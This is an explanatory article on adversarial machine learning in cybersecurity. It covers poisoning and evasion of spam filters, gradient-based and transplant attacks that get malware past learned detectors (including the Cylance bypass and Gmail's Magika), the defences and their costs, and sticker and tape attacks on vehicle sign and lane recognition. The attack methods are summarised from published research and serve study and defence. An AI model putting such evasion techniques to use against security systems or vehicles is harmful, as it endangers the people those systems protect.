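# Adversarial machine learning as a cybersecurity threat: how learned components widen the attack surface

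## Why a machine-learning component is a new kind of target

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They filter mail, detect malware, recognise road signs for cars and monitor sensors in industrial plants. Security engineers adopted them largely because hand-written rules kept missing new attacks. An intrusion detector that has learned what normal network traffic looks like can flag unusual traffic that nobody described in advance.

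A learned component also widens a system's attack surface, the set of all points at which an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes the extra exposure to the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. An attacker can target the data, the trained model or the model's answers, as well as everything that is open to attack in ordinary software.

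### How a classifier reaches a decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Usually, people supply correctly labeled examples, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier then sorts new, unlabeled inputs.

The model receives only features that other software extracts from an email, such as a list of its words and some facts from the header. It combines these features into a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into a verdict.

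SpamBayes, a free mail filter, scores words by how often they appeared in past spam and past legitimate mail. As Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, the raw score of a word is *s* / (*s* + *h*), where *s* is the share of past spam that contains the word and *h* is the share of past legitimate mail that contains it. A word found in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail scores about 0.95. Because a few sightings are weak evidence, the filter pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a preset value. It then combines the scores of the most telling words into one message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message at 0.15 or below is labelled legitimate, one above 0.9 is labelled spam, and anything in between is labelled "unsure".

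Whoever sets a spam filter's threshold has to trade one error against another. A lower threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and set both to block 10% of legitimate mail. They attributed part of this high rate to messages that users had mislabelled. To get a spam message past such a filter, an attacker only has to move its score below the threshold.

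### One mail filter, from collected mail to delivered mail

Nelson and colleagues studied a setup in which an organisation runs the SpamBayes filter for all its staff and retrains it every week on incoming mail. An attacker can reach the filter at six points.

The first target is the training data, since anyone with an email account can add to what a spam filter learns from. Poisoning means tampering with training data, or with the model during training, so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. In the attack Nelson and colleagues studied, the attacker had no control over message headers, and every attack message was correctly labeled as spam in training. The messages held tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter then learned to associate with spam. Once 101 such messages, about 1%, were in a training set of 10,000, the filter blocked or marked as uncertain so much legitimate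 mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. The percentage somewhat understates how much text the attacker needed, because the attack messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail combined.

The next target is the training process, which runs on source code and third-party libraries, and sometimes on an outside company's machines. Whoever controls these can poison the model without sending any mail, and may also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A backdoored mail filter would treat a message normally unless it contained, say, one odd phrase. Attackers can also plant backdoors through training data, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that they then need control twice, first to insert the poisoned examples and later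 to put the trigger into a live message.

Training produces a model file, which for SpamBayes is little more than a table of words and counts. An intruder who can write to the file can poison the model by editing or replacing it. An intruder who can read the file gains much of what a white-box attack requires, which is full knowledge of the model, including its design, settings and training data. Defenders test against white-box attacks to see how badly the model can fail against the best-informed opponent.

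Defenders cannot close the entry point that live input gives an attacker. A mail filter, for example, has to accept messages from strangers. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model, itself unchanged, gives the answer the attacker wants. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A spammer might create one by adding innocent words to the bottom of the usual advertisement.

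Another part of the attack surface is the query interface, meaning any way to submit an input and see the result. A mail filter seldom offers one officially, but a spammer can open an account behind the filter and watch which test messages arrive. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers. With enough answers, the attacker can attempt model extraction, which means either working out the model's internal details or training an imitation of it, known as a surrogate model, on which to prepare further attacks. Black-box attackers still know something about the model. Spammers, for example, know that a mail filter looks at words. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that anyone attacking such a system knows what task it performs, and so has a fair idea of its features and training data.

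The sixth point is the surrounding software, such as the mail server, the code that unpacks attachments, and the operating system. Attackers target it in familiar ways, such as stealing passwords or sending malformed files that crash a program.

### How researchers came upon the problem

Early enthusiasts thought that a filter which learned from the content of messages would solve the problem of spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that spammers could get round any other barrier but had to deliver their message, so if software could recognise the message, "there is no way they can get around that." Later that year he added that the words which make mail look innocent differ from one recipient to the next, so spammers could not find out what they were.

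John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam-filter project, tested this and presented the results in a talk at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) later reported that when he simply added random words to a spam, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He had more success when he also collected feedback. He sent 10,000 spams with random words to one user, each with a hidden remote image that reported back when the message had been delivered, and trained a second filter on the results. This gave him a small set of words that could carry a spam past the first filter. He called the method impractical, and turning off remote images defeats it. There was also an easier way to find such words. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that his filter counted around 40% of the uncommon words found near his own email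 address online as purely legitimate, so part of the vocabulary his filter trusted was public.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modeled the contest between a classifier and an adversary as a formal game in which each has its own gains and losses. Their test filter used naive Bayes, the standard method of the time, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It missed 94 of 481 spam messages when it was not under attack, and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 well-chosen words to each. This adversary knew everything about the filter, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. Their adversary could only send messages to a test account. In more than half of the completed runs, it found a disguise within 17% of the smallest change possible. This typically took between 9,000 and 261,000 test messages,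 depending on the filter and the word list. The search failed at its first step in 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

By 2006, research on this question had extended beyond spam. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used a network intrusion detector as their running example and asked whether an adversary could "mis-train" it, or impair it so badly that its administrators would switch it off. They sorted the possible attacks along three axes that later classifications still use, and proposed some defences, which they described as speculative.

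Deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind modern image recognition, were vulnerable in the same way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They succeeded with every image they tried on every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. One well-known network labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective than these calculated changes. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly, but calculated changes about one sixteenth as large caused them to misclassify every digit.

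This paper gave adversarial examples their name, and many people date the field from it. Biggio and Roli object that the first adversarial examples were the doctored spam messages of 2004. The earlier examples matter because many readers took the paper's result for a flaw peculiar to deep networks. Far simpler linear classifiers have it too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also stressed, so replacing a deep network with a simpler model does not solve the problem. More than a decade later, researchers were still working out how widespread the effect is in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

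### How a learned weakness differs from a software bug

A bug is a place where code does something its programmer did not intend, and it can be fixed by correcting the faulty line and shipping a patch. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) mentions a bug of this kind, a buffer overflow in a component of Symantec's Norton AntiSpam, where data could spill past the memory set aside for it. The paper also reports Wittel and Wu's own attack on SpamBayes, which involved no malfunction.

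Researchers started from a spam a few lines long, which SpamBayes scored at 1.0, and added common English words at random, making 1,000 versions at each length. With 100 added words, 943 versions passed as legitimate and the filter marked the other 57 as unsure. With 200, all passed. Every version was an ordinary, permitted email. The researchers wrote that the attack had caused the filter "to do exactly what it was designed to do", which was to accept messages with many good features and few bad ones. There was no faulty code to patch, because the formula had correctly processed the counts it was given.

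Wittel and Wu tried the obvious remedy, retraining. After they added the original spam to the training data, 735 of the 100-word versions and all of the 200-word versions still got through. But a second filter, CRM114, let nothing through in the same tests, and Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages lacked most of the header information that real filters rely on. A filter's exposure seems to depend a good deal on its design and training data.

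Retraining on the attack messages works much better. In Lowd and Meek's experiments on the Hotmail data, added words cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%. After retraining on doctored messages, both filters were back within about 1.4% of where they had started. This held for one round, and Lowd and Meek assume "(and hope!)" that a defender can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

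Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spam filter and an attacker that repeatedly adapt to each other. The attacker adds words that the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. The next filter trains on spam full of those words and stops treating them that way, so the attacker drops them. The filter after that trains on spam without the words and treats them as signs of legitimate mail again, so the attacker brings them back. The filter's performance swung between two levels and never settled. Retraining had moved the weakness without removing it. The simulated attacker was simple, and a filter designed to anticipate tampering did better than a plain one in every round, so defence was worth the effort even though no round of it was final.

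Even retraining an image classifier from scratch on different data may not protect it. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on non-overlapping halves of a collection of digit images, and a relatively large fraction of the adversarial examples made for one network also fooled the other. Among six digit classifiers of different designs, the share of adversarial examples made for one classifier that also fooled another ranged from 2% to 87%.

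Some learned weaknesses can be repaired cleanly, as ordinary bugs can. Graham-Cumming found that he could dilute a spam filter's word database by flooding the filter with spams that each contained a single nonsense word. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 real spams delivered, and a designer can stop the attack by deleting rare words from the database or by not letting the filter train on its own verdicts. But such a repair gives no assurance that the next attack will fail. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no such proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, so people adopt defences because they appear to work. Most ordinary software has no proof of security either, but a patch for a known hole in it usually stays effective.

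### What stays the same

Most of the system around a model is conventional software with conventional flaws. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and found that the most frequent vulnerabilities were denial of service, where an attacker makes a program stop responding, and buffer overflows. The components behind the most severe vulnerabilities included pickle and joblib, two Python tools for saving trained models, and log4j, a general-purpose logging library. TensorFlow and OpenCV, two of the most popular projects, had some of the most reported flaws, though popular code also gets more scrutiny.

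The security goals of integrity (correct behaviour), availability (working service) and confidentiality (secrecy) also apply to learned components. A spam message that gets past a filter violates its integrity. Poisoning that leads staff to switch the filter off violates availability, and an outsider who recovers private mail from the model violates confidentiality. Attackers can often achieve the same ends with older methods. For example, someone who already has the mail administrator's password can turn the filter off without working out which words it treats as signs of legitimate mail.

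## Getting past security software that learns

A spammer without the administrator's password has to write a message that gets past the spam filter. Malware authors face the same task with antivirus scanners, phishers with mail and web filters, and intruders with network traffic detectors. These systems score their input much as a spam filter does, so an attacker has to lower the score while keeping the message, program or intrusion effective.

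### How small changes lower a score

A linear spam filter gives each word a fixed weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail, and adds up the weights of the words it finds. Suppose a message scores 2.0 and the filter blocks anything that scores 0 or more. The spammer knows some harmless words with a weight of −0.4 each. Adding five of them lowers the score to 2.0 − 5 × 0.4 = 0, which the filter still blocks. Adding a sixth lowers it to −0.4, and the message gets through with the original advertisement intact.

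The score is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w their weights and b a constant. The inputs that score 0 form a flat boundary between the two verdicts. The score changes fastest when the features change in proportion to their weights, and moving one unit in that direction changes it by ‖w‖, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. With two features weighted 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5, so an input that scores 2.0 lies 0.4 from the boundary.

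Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used this distance in *DeepFool* (2015) to attack neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that the attack treats the boundary as flat near the current input, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats the calculation from there. The formula gives the minimum change needed, but a spammer cannot add a quarter of a word, so a real attack usually needs a larger change.

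Inputs with many features are especially exposed, because the total effect of tiny changes grows with the number of features. If an input has 1,000 features whose weights all have size 0.01, and the attacker moves each feature by 0.3 in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 3. That would carry the 2.0 message well across the boundary. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* presents this accumulation of small, deliberately chosen changes as the main cause of adversarial examples.

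### Following the gradient

In a non-linear model, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so the attacker can't use a fixed list of weights to decide what to change. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which is a list of slopes showing how fast the score would rise if each feature increased slightly. A linear filter's gradient is w for every input, but a neural network's gradient varies with the input, so the attacker has to recompute it as the input changes.

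*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) turned this into a general attack. The attack starts with a malicious sample, computes the gradient of the score and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step breaks a limit, such as a maximum number of changes, the attack moves the sample back to the limit. It repeats this until the score stops falling. The attack deliberately goes well past the threshold because a defender could adjust the threshold slightly and catch a sample that only just crossed it.

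The researchers tried the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless documents. The detectors counted structural keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. With the detectors set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who did not know the detector but trained an imitation of it on only 100 files did nearly as well.

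Neural networks seemed much harder to evade in the same test, partly because the attack itself failed. Far from the boundary, their scores were almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each sample towards known harmless files, which got the search moving and made the networks much easier to evade. A detector that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another that searches differently, which matters for every defence described below.

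*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reduced the search to a single step. Its fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the model's error J and moves every feature by the same small amount ε in whichever direction makes the error larger:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the input. With ε set to 0.25 and pixel values running from 0 to 1, one network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

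Decision trees, which many malware detectors use, have no useful gradient because their scores jump from one value to another. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker can instead run the gradient method on an imitation of the detector that has a useful gradient, then try the result on the real detector.

### A changed file still has to run

These calculations all take place in feature space, among the numbers a model receives, but the attacker has to deliver a real program, email or stream of network packets, which exists in problem space. The gap between the two is small for images, because changing a pixel changes a feature directly, but wide for programs. Following the gradient may require one fewer system call and a different distribution of bytes, and there may be no obvious way to edit the malware to have exactly those features and still work.

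Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real attack must satisfy:

- The attacker must have the means to make the change. Adding code to a finished app is usually feasible, while removing code may break it.
- The altered object must keep its meaning, which for malware means that it still does its damage.
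- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive any cleaning that the defender applies before the model sees it, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints causes changes the attacker did not intend. An added function call, for example, needs valid parameters and supporting code, which alter other features. If the original features are x and the ideal change is δ, the finished file has features x + δ + η, where η now stands for the side effects. These may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker often cannot compute them in advance. An evasive point in feature space is therefore necessary for a real attack, but it guarantees one only if the attacker can also turn every permitted change of features into a working object.

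Android malware can meet these constraints and still evade detection. Pierazzi and colleagues built a tool that transplants code from harmless apps into malware, behind conditions that are never true when the app runs. The malware kept its malicious behaviour but gained features of harmless software. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they attacked DREBIN, a well-known linear detector, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Every app the tool successfully produced evaded the detector it targeted. The transplant took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

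The 100% figure excludes apps that crashed the research tool, and the attacker knew everything about the detector. The result is still strong evidence against the hardened version. A single transplant adds many features at once, so the number of features an attacker must change was a poor measure of the work involved.

*Phantomware* (2026) points out that a given piece of malware may have no working variant that evades a given detector, in which case no search method will find one. The number of variants that attacks produce also varies widely from sample to sample, and is sometimes zero. An average success rate can hide files that an attacker cannot disguise at all.

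The constraints also differ by target. Nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change as many as the program will tolerate. A phishing message has to convince a human reader. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a fake bank message with the bank's logo. A filter can catch it by checking whether the logo matches the sender's domain. The phisher can alter the logo so that the filter no longer recognises it, but only slightly, because the customer still has to. (The real phishing pages that researchers have collected mostly use cruder tricks.)

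Intruders on a network can shape their traffic to resemble normal traffic, which researchers call mimicry, but their packets must still carry a working exploit. Biggio and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders draw the detector's boundary tightly around legitimate traffic, because an intruder may not be able to imitate it that closely while delivering an exploit. They expect such a detector to raise more false alarms.

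### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed that the commercial antivirus product CylancePROTECT had a weakness much like that of the early spam filters. The product used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and benign. The researchers' account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes "a peculiar bias towards a specific game". According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's program files, perhaps to stop the product from flagging them by mistake.

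The researchers added text strings from the game to the end of malicious files. The malware itself did not change, but its score changed enough for it to avoid detection. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports their finding that the method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the method as a "universal bypass". The CERT Coordination Center's public vulnerability notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), gives the reported success rate as about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests as 50%. An attacker would need little effort at either rate, according to the notice. Cylance learned of the problem on July 18, the day Skylight published it, and sent customers an automatic patch three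 days later. The company said it had added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance called the problem fully remediated. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the particular strings Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this view on attacks against image recognition and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files hindered attackers. For network traffic, it saw some evidence that deception remained fairly easy. The results Pierazzi and colleagues published three months later support its pessimistic view, at least for Android apps. Cylance could reverse its decision to use whitelisting, but the network's reliance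 on features that outsiders can add is harder to remove.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The PDF, Android and Cylance results are old, and both detectors and malware have changed since. The main public benchmark for current detectors is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. The files all first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard tree-based detector on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious ones.

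The benchmark also contains a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files. Every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed these files at first, but at least five unrelated products recognised each one in a scan a month or more later. The detector did much worse on this set. Joyce and colleagues measured its performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged files that really are malicious over stricter and looser thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1, and theirs scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.57 on the challenge set mixed with harmless files.

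That comparison exaggerates the drop, because the measure falls when malicious files are rare, and they make up half of the ordinary test files but only about 2% of the challenge mixture. A fairer comparison mixes the same harmless files with 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data. Malicious files are even rarer in that mixture, yet the detector scored 0.90, so it handled unfamiliar files far better than evasive ones. The challenge files were chosen without using the detector, so whatever got them past the commercial products also worked, to a large degree, on a model their makers had never seen. The benchmark does not show how the files evaded detection, and many may have used ordinary concealment, such as compressing or encrypting the program, without being designed to fool a learned model.

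Deliberate attacks have improved too, and they now need less information. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked seven Android malware detectors while seeing only the verdict on each app, "benign" or "malicious". Their program uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. At each step it either transplants another piece of harmless code into the malware or submits the app to the detector. It evaded the detectors in 78.8% of attempts on average. Older attacks did clearly worse when given the same pieces of code and the same information.

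The program first practises on a stand-in detector, where it learns a strategy it can reuse against others. When McFadden and colleagues reused the strategy on a new target, it succeeded 82% more often, in relative terms, than apps that had already fooled the stand-in. An attacker who has learned to evade one detector has therefore done much of the work needed to evade the next, even if the next uses a different design or different features.

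*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) examines Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail scans attachments for known malware, then uses Magika to help choose a specialised scanner for each file, such as one for PDFs or one for Windows programs. If an attacker makes Magika misidentify a malicious file, Gmail sends it to the wrong scanner, and the attacker never has to beat the one that would have recognised it.

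Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and Google had published the model. Using a gradient-based search, the researchers found that changing 13 bytes was enough to fool it in 90% of cases across seven common formats, while the files remained valid. With permission from the Gmail team, they also sent a malicious PDF through the live service to their own account. To do this, they also had to choose malware that popular antivirus scanners did not yet detect and remove the file's extension, which would stop the file from opening normally on some recipients' computers. This single delivery is a proof of concept and provides little evidence of how often the whole attack would work.

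### What the defences cost

Testing a defence properly requires an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Many published results rely on weaker tests.

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. During training, the defender searches for the permitted change to each example that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the changed example correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, this method cut a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its error rate on ordinary digits. The network's average confidence on the altered digits it still misclassified was 81.4%.

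The loss of accuracy was greater on Magika, where Nasr and colleagues trained versions to withstand changes of 5, 10 and 15 bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% at 10 bytes and to below 90% at 15, a serious loss for a service with so many users. Attackers who changed more bytes than the training had allowed for succeeded almost every time, and the researchers dropped the method.

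McFadden and colleagues trained an Android detector on examples generated by their own attack. Neither that attack nor an older one then succeeded more than 17% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. A detector trained against the older attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Protection also weakened as the attacker gained kinds of modification that the detector had not been trained on.

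*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found the same limit with two unrelated attacks: PGD, a multi-step relative of the fast gradient sign method, and MalGuise, which searches through a tree of possible modifications. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD, and training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. An adaptive attacker can therefore look for an attack that the defender did not train against.

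**Features that are hard to change** limit how an attacker can disguise malware. Gimenez and colleagues picked 40 features of Windows programs that an attacker without the source code would struggle to manipulate, such as the number of functions a program imports. They compared these with the thousands of features in the older EMBER format by running eight ready-made attacks on 200 malware samples per detector. In the table, accuracy is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

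| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary files | Malware that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees), EMBER features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Same, with adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Same, keeping only features that sample attacks never lowered | 95.2% | 100% |
| Random forest, 40 hard-to-change features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic trees, 40 hard-to-change features | 76.2% | 100% |

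On these figures, choosing features carefully adds a lot of protection and lowers accuracy by one or two points. But the attacks were weak by current standards. They used only the detector's output, were limited to 60 seconds each, and were not designed with these defences in mind. The random forest's 100% was measured in these tests, and an adaptive attacker might well lower it.

**Certified robustness** means proving that no attack within stated limits, including an adaptive one, can change the detector's verdict. Most such proofs cover only small changes to the input, so they do little against malware, which an attacker can change extensively as long as the program still works. Gimenez and colleagues start from the modifications available to the attacker. If none of these can lower the value of any feature, and the detector is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature's value never lowers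 the score, then no series of modifications can turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. In the spam example, a monotonic filter would have no negative weights, so adding the six harmless words could not lower the message's score.

The table shows that accuracy fell to 76.2% with a monotonic detector, which cannot count anything in a file's favour. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware that lost 13% of its detection rate on average and raised many false alarms. The proof also depends on the features. Monotonic trees on the full EMBER set resisted attack only 73.5% of the time, because some of those features are proportions, and an attacker can lower the proportion of one byte by adding others.

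Gimenez and colleagues also proved the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitably processed features. The low accuracy is therefore avoidable if someone can find the right features. They tried to learn these features from examples of attacks and reached 93.0% accuracy and 96.0% resistance, but without a guarantee for attacks outside those examples. Even a full proof covers only the modifications on the defender's list. An attacker who has the malware's source code can make others, such as removing imported functions. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest, but had not tested, that an attacker could also start from a harmless app and add as little malicious code as possible.

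Google adopted a defense that puts **a secret in the model**. Retraining Magika privately from a different random start reduced the success rate of 10-byte attacks from 90% to 35%, but attackers regained most of that loss by training several imitations of their own. Nasr and colleagues then scrambled each file's bytes with one round of the AES cipher, under a secret key, before the model read them. In their tests, an attacker who knew the method and trained 512 imitations with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and, according to the researchers, does not greatly reduce accuracy. It does not stop someone who steals the key and the model, or who can make a very large number of test submissions.

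The CERT Coordination Center's main advice to makers of security products is to **layer several detectors**, keeping signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning. Gmail's other checks made the attack harder, because the researchers had to satisfy the signature scan and the file-name rules as well as fool Magika. But they knew about those checks and got past all of them with one file. Layers also help less when one decides what the next will examine, as Magika does. A layer that uses machine learning, such as a language-model assistant that reads security alerts, adds its own attack surface.

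The challenge set in EMBER2024 gives some idea of how much protection layering offers. About 70 antivirus products, using signatures, rules and machine learning, scanned each of those 6,315 files, and none flagged any of them at first. The products' results are not fully independent, since some vendors license each other's engines or share data. Most malware does not get past all of them, and each file that did was recognised by several products when VirusTotal rescanned it at least 30 days later.

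## Misleading the sensors of vehicles

Someone who alters a road sign has much less control over what the model receives than a malware author, who can test a file and then deliver exactly the same bytes. The car's camera photographs the sign from changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is. To affect how the car drives, the altered sign has to fool the model in most of those pictures, and the rest of the driving system then has to act on the mistake.

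### From the road to the steering wheel

Driving systems work in stages. Cameras supply images, which capture colour and text. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, a set of 3D positions where the laser hit something. Radar does much the same with radio waves but gives a coarser picture. Detection software, now mostly neural networks, picks out cars, people, lane lines and signs. Tracking software follows each object from one frame to the next, so a single misread frame does little harm. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns these into steering, braking and acceleration.

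Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) traced one such path in detail, from camera to steering, after the Chinese company's researchers had broken into the car's driving computer. One large neural network processed the camera images and produced many outputs, including the positions of lane lines. Other code then discarded false lines and added the rest to an internal map, which the controller used to steer. The controller did not read the sensors directly, so anyone who could change what the camera recorded could change where the car went.

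An outsider with no network access can change the objects a vehicle's sensors detect, or send light, sound or radio waves into the sensors. Some of these attacks involve no machine learning. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which a laser permanently destroyed a camera's optical sensor, and others in which researchers made a Tesla Model S misjudge the distance of obstacles by spoofing its camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

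### Making an altered object work from every angle

The gradient methods used against malware detectors also work on images, but the results are fragile. A pattern computed for one picture often stops working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by searching for a pattern that works on average over many viewing conditions. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

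E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original object, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a viewing condition drawn at random from a chosen range, such as a rotation combined with a change of brightness. P is the probability the classifier gives to y. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, λ sets how much that difference counts, and E is the average over all the conditions. In practice, the program draws a new batch of conditions at each step and follows the average gradient.

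The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern for any viewpoint from which the attack fails. For example, a pattern that gets the wrong label with probability 0.99 from one viewpoint but only 0.05 from four others has an average logarithm of about −2.4. A pattern with a probability of 0.6 from all five averages −0.51, so the search ranks it higher.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make a standard image classifier see it as a rifle. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in 2. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100. Making such a pattern work across a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the object. The researchers also had full knowledge of the classifier, which an attacker at the roadside would not have.

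### Stickers, tape and projected signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The experiment averaged over conditions in a similar way, but added real photographs of signs to the simulated conditions because simulation can miss physical effects. The search also favoured printable colours and confined the changes to patches resembling graffiti.

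The classifier classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "Speed Limit 45" in every image taken from 15 fixed positions. When the researchers filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier misclassified a stop sign with a different set of stickers in 87.5% of drive-by frames.

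The tests did not use a car's driving system. The researchers had built both classifiers and knew everything about them. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images that produced the intended wrong label fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

Keen Lab tested attacks on a real Tesla running 2018 software. The team first tried to make a lane line disappear. Altering the digital image worked, and patches around a real line also removed it from the car's display, but Keen Lab judged even the smallest effective patches so conspicuous that a driver would notice them. It suspected that lines were hard to hide because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered ones. Adding a line was much easier. The network detected a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection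 as a continuation of the lane, and the car, which was steering itself, followed them into the lane for oncoming traffic.

Keen Lab also turned on the windscreen wipers of a dry car by showing a computed image on a television screen. Tesla replied that drivers do not encounter a television in front of the windscreen, and that they can override the steering at any time and should be ready to. The point about steering is reasonable for a system that requires an attentive driver, but it does not apply to a vehicle without one. The stickers were cheap, but the research behind them relied on access to the driving computer, which let Keen Lab test altered images on the network itself. A vandal could not do this.

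McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported a simpler attack. The security company's researchers designed four stickers to fool their own classifier, then put them on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems, misread the sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one by one, and the cars still made the same error when only a two-inch strip of black tape remained, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. When the driver switched on cruise control with a double tap of the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before it reached that speed.

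The tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle, but McAfee called its testing of that vehicle very limited. The company also described the attack as "highly academic at this time". The tape is arguably weak evidence about adversarial examples, since finding it did not require gradients. But it shows that a commercial camera could make a large error because of a change that many people who saw the sign did not notice.

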